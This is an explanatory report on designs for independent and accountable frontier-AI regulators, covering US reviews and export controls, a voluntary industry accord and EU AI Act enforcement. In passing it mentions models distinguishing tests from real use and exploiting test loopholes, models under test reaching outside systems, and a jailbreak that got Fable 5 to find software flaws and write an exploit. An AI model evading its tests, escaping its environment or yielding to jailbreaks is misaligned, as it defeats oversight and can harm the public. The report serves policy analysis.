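# Independent and accountable regulators for advanced AI: the main design proposals

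## What an independent and accountable AI regulator would have to do

A regulator of advanced AI is a body with legal powers over the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Governments have only begun to create such bodies. As of December 2026, the United States relies on case-by-case reviews of new models and a voluntary accord, the European Union has an AI Office, and Britain is still debating what to set up. Proposals for stronger institutions include public agencies that license developers, mandatory testing with a government veto, industry-funded bodies that police their own members, competing private regulators licensed by government, certificates that give legal protection, and compulsory insurance.

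Support for some kind of outside check now extends to the industry. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that by the summer of 2026 the heads of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) and OpenAI (Sam Altman) had each published a plan for outsiders to examine the most capable models before public release. They disagreed about who should have final authority. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release from its first day, Hassabis wanted an industry-funded body under federal supervision, and Altman wanted an international forum led by the United States. Each plan would give a small group of people power over a very large industry, so it matters who could pressure them and who could correct them.

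### Frontier models and their dangers

A general-purpose AI model can perform many kinds of task, such as writing text and computer code. A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time, and the developer is the company that trains it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier models as those no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests, so a model stops qualifying as its rivals improve. Laws more often define them by the amount of computing power used in training. A developer can calculate that amount before the model is finished, but it is an imperfect measure of capability. Developers can now also improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, and a training threshold does not count that computing power (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*).

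The proposals mostly address three dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Models can find weaknesses in software and write code to exploit them. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and report that criminals and state-linked groups already use such tools. Models can also supply expert laboratory instructions for making a biological weapon. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices do this. It is unclear how much the difficulty of getting and handling the materials still protects the public. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The warning signs for this are indirect. Models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use and at finding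 loopholes in tests, so a dangerous ability could escape notice.

The evidence for these dangers is uneven. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that cyberattacks using AI already happen, whereas biological misuse and loss of control have not yet produced frequent incidents. An AI regulator would often have to act on tests and forecasts instead of the crash counts available to a car-safety regulator, and a developer that disliked a decision could fairly object that nothing had happened yet. But waiting also carries risks, and developers are poorly placed to judge them because much of the damage would fall on other people. Bengio and colleagues also note that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one.

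### What developers know and outsiders do not

Developers know what data they trained a model on, what went wrong during training and how the model performed on internal tests. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) lists seven things that developers have and outsiders usually lack: the model itself, the data, the design documents, the logs of how people use the system, expertise, computing power and technical tools. An order to hand over the model would provide only the first. Outsiders cannot build a copy instead, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Bengio and colleagues estimate that this cost has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020.

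A regulator knows least about models that a developer uses only inside the company, which can be more capable than anything on sale. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) observes that internal use brings none of the user complaints, tests by researchers and press coverage that follow a public release. Employees may also work with versions that comply with any request. A regulator needs information to decide where to look, but has to look to get that information. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers report the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of internal models, partly in public and partly in private.

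Somebody outside an AI company has to see its confidential material and reach a verdict that others can trust, because public documents are not enough. Brundage and colleagues argue that these documents rarely show the exact conditions of a test, or whether a company softened or withheld bad results. Some details should also stay secret, because attackers could use them to defeat a model's safeguards.

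### Authority and independence

Authority means an institution's legal powers to set rules, access information, conduct examinations, give orders and punish. Kwon and Casper give two examples from older industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has inspectors on site at nuclear facilities, with real-time access to monitoring data, and drug companies must give the Food and Drug Administration their trial plans and results before and during testing. An institution can have one of these powers without the others. A laboratory that tests models only when developers invite it may have plenty of expertise but almost no authority.

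A regulator is independent if it can reach and publish a judgement without the consent of those affected by it. A driving examiner is independent if neither the learner nor the driving school can change the result. *Searching for Real Regulatory Independence* (The Regulatory Review, 2016) likens regulators to judges and sports referees. A regulator needs independence from both industry and the executive (the president or ministers of the day), and it can easily have one without the other. A regulator is captured when it puts the interests of those it regulates, or of a political patron, ahead of the public's.

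Industry seldom needs bribes to capture a regulator, which deals with the same companies all the time, depends on them for information and hires from the same pool of specialists. The OECD's *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016) treats staffing and financing as two of the ways that pressure can reach a regulator. The OECD found that over half the regulators it surveyed placed no restrictions on the jobs that professional staff took before or after their service. Capture can also take the form of strict rules that favour established companies. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams for a complicated certification process, and Axios reports that some critics fear safety rules would entrench them against start-ups.

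The usual American safeguard for a regulator's independence from the executive was a rule that the president could remove members of certain commissions only for cause, such as neglect of duty. On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court struck down that protection for the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court reasoned that an agency which issues binding rules, judges cases and sues in court exercises executive power, and that because the Constitution gives that power to the president, the president must be able to dismiss the people who use it. The same day, the Court kept the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve because of the central bank's distinct history.

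Rebecca Slaughter, the dismissed commissioner, had argued that independence lets commissions decide on the merits and the facts, as Texas Standard reported. The majority responded that officials with such power must answer to the elected president. Under the ruling, the more authority Congress gave a federal AI commission, the less it could protect the members from dismissal. Congress could still require a quorum, or a supermajority that includes at least one vote from the minority party, though this would slow decisions somewhat.

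Legal independence also differs from independence in practice. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, describe how researchers score each. For legal, or formal, independence they read the statute: how long the head serves, who can dismiss the head, where the budget comes from, who can overturn a decision. For independence in practice, or de facto independence, they look at such things as how often people move between the agency and politics or industry, how often the two sides are in contact, and who influences the budget. For 16 European regulators, with both scores on a scale from 0 to 1, the best-fitting line for independence from politicians was:

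de facto independence = 0.32 + 0.37 × formal independence

The line predicts that a regulator scoring 0.7 on paper will score only 0.11 higher in practice than one scoring 0.4. Even that difference is uncertain, because the standard error of the slope (0.43) is larger than the slope, and formal independence accounts for about 5% of the variation in practice. Sixteen cases are too few to rule out a real but modest link. But some of the mismatches are large. Germany's financial regulator appeared more independent in practice than on paper, while Sweden's had strong legal protection that did not seem to make it independent in practice. Older agencies also seem to have more independence from politicians in practice, so a new regulator may have less.

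### Accountability

Accountability is a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This is the standard definition, from the public-administration scholar Mark Bovens in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). For example, when a driver contests a parking fine, the city has to justify it to a tribunal, which can question the evidence and cancel the fine.

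On this definition, a regulator that only puts documents on a website is transparent but not accountable, because no particular body has to examine them. Control also differs from accountability, because a minister can tell a regulator in advance what to decide without hearing any explanation from it. Consequences can be formal, such as a fine or a veto, or informal, such as a hostile televised hearing. They can also come from somebody other than the forum. Many ombudsmen, the officials who investigate complaints about public bodies, can only expose a failure and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister.

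Independence and accountability conflict because any power to punish a regulator for poor work can also be used to influence its decisions. A legislature that can cut a careless regulator's budget can also cut the budget of a careful one that has annoyed a large employer. Officials whom a minister can dismiss for incompetence will think about the minister before they rule against a favoured company. Yet a regulator that nobody can question may come to serve the industry, or its own convenience, without anyone being able to find out. The OECD's rule is that independence must not weaken accountability.

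Most of the practical remedies let others review a decision afterwards but keep them from dictating it beforehand. A fixed term lets an official outlast the anger over one decision, and someone else can be appointed when it ends. Published reasons let critics check the regulator's reasoning. On appeal, a court can annul a decision that breaks the law or has no basis in the evidence, although judges are badly placed to decide how much biological risk is tolerable. Auditors can examine how the regulator spent its money and whether it followed its own procedures. Legislators can use the regulator's regular reports to question it in public and change the statute. *Slaughter* has weakened the fixed term for American commissions, so they would have to rely more on courts, auditors and Congress.

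Funding remains a weak point, because an annual budget gives a government a yearly chance to show displeasure with a regulator without dismissing anyone. Risk&Regulation's *Are regulators the new men in black* reports that 88% of the regulators that get their budgets from the executive, in an OECD survey of 48 regulators, get them one year at a time.

### Licences, certificates, audits and registers

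Registration requires a company to tell the authorities who it is and what it does. It involves no judgement of quality. Kwon and Casper note that New York's AI law, the RAISE Act, requires developers to register, while California's SB 53 does not. But even New York's register identifies only the companies, and not the models they run internally.

An audit is a formal examination of a company or its products against a standard, and it ends in findings. Brundage and colleagues divide auditing into verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true, such as a developer's statement of how much computing power it used for training, and evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a system or an organisation. A private organisation that assesses a developer against a standard is called a verifier. Certification goes further than findings by formally stating that the company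 or product meets the standard, and it may be voluntary.

A licence is official permission without which an activity is unlawful. A restaurant may be registered with the city, audited by an inspector and certified for hygiene, but it still cannot legally sell alcohol without a licence. With AI, it always matters who or what holds the licence. Government can license the developer, as it does a bank, or the model, as it does a medicine. It can also license the examiner, as it does a garage that inspects cars, but this places no new restriction on developers unless another rule requires them to use a licensed examiner.

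Developers keep changing frontier models after release, which makes oversight harder. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically once their underlying assumptions no longer hold. A certificate or licence based on an old audit can be misleading for the same reason.

### Enforcement by degrees

Enforcement is the use of authority to make people comply. In tax collection, for example, most taxpayers pay after a little information and persuasion because they know that penalties exist. *Responsive Regulation and Taxation* (Braithwaite, 2007) describes a tax authority that turns to more intrusive measures only when mild ones fail. This approach is part of a wider theory called responsive regulation, which the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite developed and usually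 drew as a pyramid. At the base, the regulator persuades. If persuasion fails, it sends a warning letter, then moves up to fines, criminal prosecution, licence suspension and, at the top, permanent loss of the licence.

The intermediate steps matter because a regulator that can only close a company down will hardly ever do so. Closure would be out of proportion to most offences, and the company knows this. Many managers obey the law because it is the law, and a regulator that opens with threats insults them and wastes money on litigation. Others obey only under threat of a penalty, and they will take advantage of a regulator that never punishes. A regulator that starts gently, becomes stricter with those who cheat and relents when they reform can deal with both kinds without knowing in advance which it has met. Even so, Braithwaite, in *Responsive regulation*, warns that money will capture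 and corrupt the process unless a third party joins the state and the industry in it.

Gradual escalation works best where the parties meet repeatedly and the first offence does limited damage. A warning letter suits a developer that files its safety reports late, but not one that makes a dangerous release, especially if it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Bengio and colleagues stress that nobody can recall weights once they are published. For such cases a regulator needs stop power, the legal power to delay, restrict or reverse the release or internal use of a model, and it must be able to use that power without trying milder steps first.

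### Five questions for any design

The proposals differ mainly in their answers to five questions.

1. Who writes the standard? It may be a legislature, an agency, an industry body or a private regulator. An honest examiner is of little use if the standard is too weak.
2. Who examines the developer? Government staff, a verifier or the developer's own employees may do it, with very different access to the model and the records.
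3. Who pays? The money can come from taxpayers, from a levy on the industry or from the company under examination. Brundage and colleagues worry about developers that shop around for a favourable auditor, and call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.
4. Who can stop a model? Some designs give this power to nobody. Where it exists, it may or may not reach models in internal use.
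5. Who reviews the regulator? Courts, legislatures and public auditors are the usual candidates. If private examiners do the work, somebody has to check them as well, and Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an examiner's accreditation.

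## United States practice in 2026: case-by-case release reviews and a voluntary accord

No federal statute requires American developers to show that a frontier model is safe before they release it. Federal officials review new models case by case, and in June 2026 they imposed export controls that led Anthropic to take its two best models offline. Six companies have also signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, promising to check their own models and hire outside auditors.

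### The executive order of June 2

On its first day, the Trump administration rescinded a Biden-era rule that required AI companies to submit safety tests to the government (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). Officials grew more cautious in 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos showed how well a model could find and exploit software flaws. On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026).

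The order gave agencies 60 days to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer would give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The developer and the government would choose those partners together. An earlier draft had a 90-day window, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, and industry representatives had argued that so long a window would slow releases.

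Nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model, but this limit applies only to that section. Another clause preserves the powers that agencies already hold by law, and the order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. Agencies could therefore still use their existing powers over AI companies, and the Commerce Department did so ten days later.

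The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that major developers may decline to join the voluntary framework and that 30 days may be too short to find the risks. The order also provided no new funding. Because the classified test measures only cyber capabilities, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify for review on that ground.

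### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on June 9, before the framework existed. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and Anthropic had 90 minutes to take the models down, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*.

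The directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on June 12. It barred access by any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that it had received no written details of the security concern. It argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to every developer would halt new releases across the industry. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

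Anthropic's later tests gave its objection some support. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same exploit demonstration. But these were the company's own tests, and outsiders had little to compare them with. Just Security noted soon after the shutdown that the government had not published the order, the reason for it or its legal basis.

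The two sides settled the matter by negotiation. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. It blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more coding requests that are harmless. Fortune (2026) reported that on June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model.

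### An export licence for a chatbot

Commerce acted under the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can privately notify a single company in writing that it needs a licence for a particular export. BIS has used these "is-informed" letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. In Anthropic's case, the licence requirement applied to the export of two models. In principle, the company could still serve American citizens and lawful residents, but it could not tell which users they were.

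Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the legal theory has several weak points. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, but it restricted all foreign nationals and identified no such use. It also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

Whether using a chatbot counts as an export at all is harder to settle. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil can count as one, but only if the company "releases" the technology. A Fable user sees the model's answers but never its weights or code. BIS has treated cloud computing, which works in a similar way, as a service outside the regulations. Commerce could argue that the answers leak the technology, because a rival can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model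 on the replies. However, the regulations do not treat sharing a program's machine-readable code with a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though engineers can sometimes work out the original source code from it.

A company called Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. S&P Global (2026) reported that, at a House budget hearing, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler confirmed that no other department had reviewed the letter and maintained that the law did not require such a review. Representatives had some leverage over Kessler because his bureau wanted to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. But the hearing came after the controls had ended, and Kessler would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had prompted them.

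### The staggered release of GPT-5.6 Sol

On June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest model at the time, but offered it only to a small group of partners at the government's request. Roytburg and Nolan reported that OpenAI shared the names of customers and officials gave feedback. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI accepted this arrangement as a short-term step but opposed it as a long-term default, partly because it kept the model from people who defend computer systems. The administration approved a general release on July 9, according to Quartz (2026).

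OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, and it had received no order, but it had just seen Commerce shut down a competitor's product. Kessler later made the connection explicit at the House hearing, saying that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the voluntary path.

### Licensing without published requirements

When Trump signed the June order, Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, argued that its voluntary programme was really a compulsory licensing system for models. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, written while Sol was still restricted, Ball claimed that events had confirmed this, and that the system's basic defect was that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get a licence. The test was classified, and the government had few people who could write a better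 one. According to Ball, senior officials had dismissed a new head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, within days. Ball has a connection with OpenAI, which stood to gain from a quicker release, and the essay opens with a disclaimer that it does not represent the company's views.

Ball also thinks delay is harmful. Developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months before rivals catch up, so each week of delay reduces what they can recover. They also improve safeguards by watching how large numbers of people use a model. And if the government lets only a few selected companies use the best models, those companies and the government gain power over everyone else.

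Officials cleared Fable 5 for general release after 18 days and Sol after 13, so Ball was too pessimistic in predicting that they would refuse every general release until they had a safety standard. But the complaint about unknown requirements still holds. Both companies had to find out through private talks what would satisfy the government, so a third developer could not have learned from either case what to build.

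The government had a serious reason to act. Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only safeguards keep Fable 5's users from those abilities, so a jailbreak that worked broadly could have given them to criminals and hostile states. Kessler testified that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of the model's spread, and he named CAISI as the office that makes such assessments. Ball also considers the security concerns legitimate. These concerns are a good argument for a short emergency pause while experts examine a reported flaw, but a weaker one for keeping the findings and the conditions for release private after that.

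This kind of review gives the government strong power to stop a release, but it has little independence from the executive. A cabinet secretary signed the letter, and no separate body had to agree. The review's independence from industry is also doubtful, because a large technology company supplied the warning and Anthropic promised staff and computing power for the government's testing as part of the settlement. That promise leaves the government partly reliant on a company it examines. Eastland and Cook reported that both developers called the June restrictions excessive, and that the administration was considering a Treasury plan for a supervised industry body.

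### The accord of September 29

The second arrangement leaves most of the work to the companies. On September 29, 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The executives were OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. (The White House's later statements list Musk's company as SpaceX.) In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) links the accord's wording to a series of incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in which models under test reached systems outside their test environments.

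The accord sets out four layers of checks, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length. The accord originally had no dates, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on December 3, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Layer | What the company promises | Date |
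|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking other systems | Roadmap by December 31, 2026; minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix any problems | December 31, 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire by December 31, 2026; no date for finishing |
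| Board committee | Oversee the controls, receive the reports and make sure problems get fixed | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027 |

The first layer covers cyber, biological and chemical threats, a broader range than the June order covers. It also applies during training, so a company that keeps its promise would monitor a model well before release. But the accord sets no level of danger at which the company must stop. The second and fourth layers resemble a large company's internal audit team and audit committee, and mainly help directors find out what their own staff are doing.

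The external auditor assesses only whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intended, so an auditor could report that a weak control worked perfectly. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common auditor or single testing method, so each company can choose both. Companies must also hire their auditors a month before they have to put minimum standards in place, which makes the problem worse. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board.

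### What happens on a breach

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The accord provides no fine and no complaints procedure if a company misses the December deadline or ignores its auditor. Trump has also spoken of a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that he gave no details of its members or powers.

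Enforcement might still come through consumer law. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* relays the suggestion that the Federal Trade Commission could punish companies that break their public promises. This would work best against a plain falsehood, such as a company claiming to have hired an auditor when it had not. It would be much harder to prove that a promise of "robust" controls was false. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the commissioners, so the commission would be unlikely to bring a case against a signatory without White House approval.

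The Cato Institute also objects that the accord leaves companies unsure when the government may intervene and with what tools. Commerce still has its export powers, so it could send a company an is-informed letter whether or not the company has kept its promises under the accord.

### Company safety frameworks

Some developers already had more detailed rules of their own, called company safety frameworks. A framework lists the dangerous abilities the developer will test for, the level at which each becomes unacceptable without stronger safeguards, and what the developer will do at that level. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework. For the release of Sol, it tested whether the model could attack the Chromium and Firefox browsers. Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself, so OpenAI concluded that it fell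 below the "Cyber Critical" threshold.

OpenAI did not treat the result as proof of safety. It acknowledged that such thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools, and it used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for jailbreaks that would work across many situations. Company frameworks supply the thresholds that the accord lacks, and an auditor could check whether a company followed its own. But the same company sets the threshold, designs the test and interprets the result. Officials asked for a restricted release of Sol even though OpenAI had placed it below the critical level, and the public had no independent assessment for judging who was right.

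### The case for self-regulation, and the main objection

Companies can write and revise rules much faster than a legislature. During the Fable dispute, developers and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. By June 30, Anthropic, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, had a draft scale. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would apparently score low on the first measure, since weaker models could do the same things. A regulator starting from nothing would probably have needed months to write such a scale.

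Hatheway (2026), a critic of self-regulation, notes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most of the researchers able to evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them, and that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power. The Cato Institute argues that letting companies choose their auditors avoids the usual drawbacks of government licensing, and that audit records could later help a court tell recklessness from an honest accident.

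Voluntary practice can also become law. The accord's signatories accept that codifying the four layers may eventually make sense, and Anthropic wants binding rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. Legislators could then copy methods that companies had already tried and drop those that failed, but only if outsiders could see which had failed. Outsiders would not learn this from a report that goes only to a company's board.

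The main objection is that nobody outside a company can make it comply. Hatheway argues that a system that depends on who is chief executive is not really a safety system, and that self-regulation fails when profit and public safety conflict. Outside testers also depend on the companies' goodwill. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements, and METR, a respected nonprofit evaluator, receives early access and computing credits from developers whose models it assesses. An auditor that needs a company's permission to see its model and the company's money to stay in business has good reason to avoid criticizing it.

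Companies can also stay out of the accord. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting in September but did not sign. Adam Gleave, who heads the safety research firm FAR.AI, had told Axios in June that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market."

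## Public regulators in Europe: the EU AI Office and the British debate

The European Union has a government regulator with binding powers over frontier developers, including American ones. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, gives these powers to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which exercises them mainly through its AI Office. The Commission could not enforce the rules for frontier models until August 2, 2026. By early December it had questioned more than 30 companies and was preparing to investigate two. Britain has a government institute that tests models, but no regulator that can act on the results.

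### What the AI Act requires of developers

The Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Each company must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that the Act presumes this risk if a model's training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Commission can also designate other models with equivalent capabilities. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. They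 must also notify the Commission once they know they are developing such a model, so the AI Office should learn of it before release. But the Act does not require a licence for the developer or the model, and a company can release a model without waiting for approval.

These duties began on August 2, 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. In the meantime, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, and The Decoder pointed out that European regulators still depended on companies to volunteer such access.

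### From questions to fines

If the AI Office suspects that a developer's safeguards against cyberattacks are weak, the European Commission can use Article 91 of the AI Act to request the documents the developer has to keep and any other information it needs to judge compliance. The Commission must state the request's legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of fines for false or incomplete answers.

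Article 92 lets the office evaluate a model itself if a developer's answers are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult a board of member state representatives. The Commission may appoint independent experts for the evaluation and request access to the model through an API (a connection that lets other software use the model) or other technical means, including source code. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes a further regulation, in force since August 10, 2026, on how developers must give access and how the Commission chooses the experts.

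Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can request steps to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The article sets no such condition for a withdrawal, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission could therefore act quickly in an emergency, though a developer would probably challenge a withdrawal requested without an evaluation. The AI Office may talk to the developer first, and the Commission can make any commitments the developer offers in those talks binding and close the matter.

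The Commission can fine a developer that refuses a "request" under Article 93. Article 101 caps the fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The cap is €600 million for a developer with sales of €20 billion, and €15 million for any developer with sales below €500 million. The same cap applies to fines for breaking the Act's rules for these models, withholding information or denying access for an evaluation. The Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and must hear its side before imposing the fine.

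The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 8, 2026, left all four powers in place. None of the four articles lets officials enter a developer's premises. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* notes that Article 75a does allow inspections and interviews, but for AI systems, such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own model.

The procedure is more orderly than the one American officials used against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, but it could be much slower. A withdrawal also covers only the EU market, so a developer in California could keep using the model internally.

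### A regulator inside the executive

The AI Office has little formal independence from the executive because it is part of the Commission, which requests the measures and imposes the fines. The Commission's members are political appointees, although the EU treaties forbid them from taking instructions from national governments.

The Commission also has other goals that could influence a case. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for the AI Office, also wants Europe to build its own models faster so that it depends less on American and Chinese ones. An official with that aim may be tempted to go easier on a European developer. The Commission also faces pressure from Washington. When it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American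 companies and threatened "a very big price", according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Nothing in the office's structure would prevent the Commission from delaying a case against an American developer to protect a trade negotiation.

The office is better protected from industry. The EU budget pays for it, so it does not need fees from the companies it examines. However, it competes with those companies to hire people who understand frontier models. Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The Commission added 38 people when enforcement began, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). About ten companies have models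 advanced enough to receive the Commission's safety questions, so the original safety unit had roughly four people for each, even if it did nothing else.

A scientific panel of 60 outside experts advises the office and puts some independent pressure on it. The Commission appointed them on June 1, 2026, for renewable two-year terms. They must have no conflicts of interest with developers, publish their interests and take no instructions from anyone. Under Article 90, a simple majority can issue a "qualified alert" when the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. An alert allows the Commission to use its powers but does not require it to. One third of the members can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, but the AI Office may refuse. The panel can therefore make it embarrassing to ignore a danger, but it cannot stop a model. Its members also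 depend on the Commission for reappointment.

Judges have more power over the Commission. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. A developer can also ask the EU courts to annul other binding decisions, but the judges then review only whether the decision was lawful. The European Parliament can question Virkkunen, but its strongest sanction is to dismiss the entire Commission, which it is unlikely to do over one AI model.

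### The code of practice

The Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks but does not specify how much testing is enough. A voluntary code of practice gives more detail. Euronews (2026) reported that independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, drafted the code, and that developers, academics and campaign groups commented on the drafts. The Commission endorsed the code in 2025. Soares lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the companies that signed. Elon Musk's X accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

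There was good reason to involve developers, since they know which tests are practical, but the code also leaves important choices to them. Under the safety chapter, each signatory writes its own safety framework and decides which levels of risk are acceptable. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, warned that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. The letter asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

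American company frameworks have the same weakness, but the AI Office can demand the evidence behind a European framework and punish false answers. Virkkunen also says the Act requires developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them. When the Commission sent companies its first requests for information, it included guidance on how to carry out such evaluations.

### Enforcement since August 2026

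The AI Office has mostly started with persuasion, as Braithwaite's theory of responsive regulation recommends. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with developers as the "first tool of choice" and states that the office may use its formal powers when talks are not sufficient.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. Virkkunen later said that about ten developers of the most advanced models had received questions about safety, and about 20 companies had received questions about copyright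 and training data. The safety questions covered protection of the models, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The copyright questions went to companies that had neither published a proper summary of their training data nor joined the informal talks.

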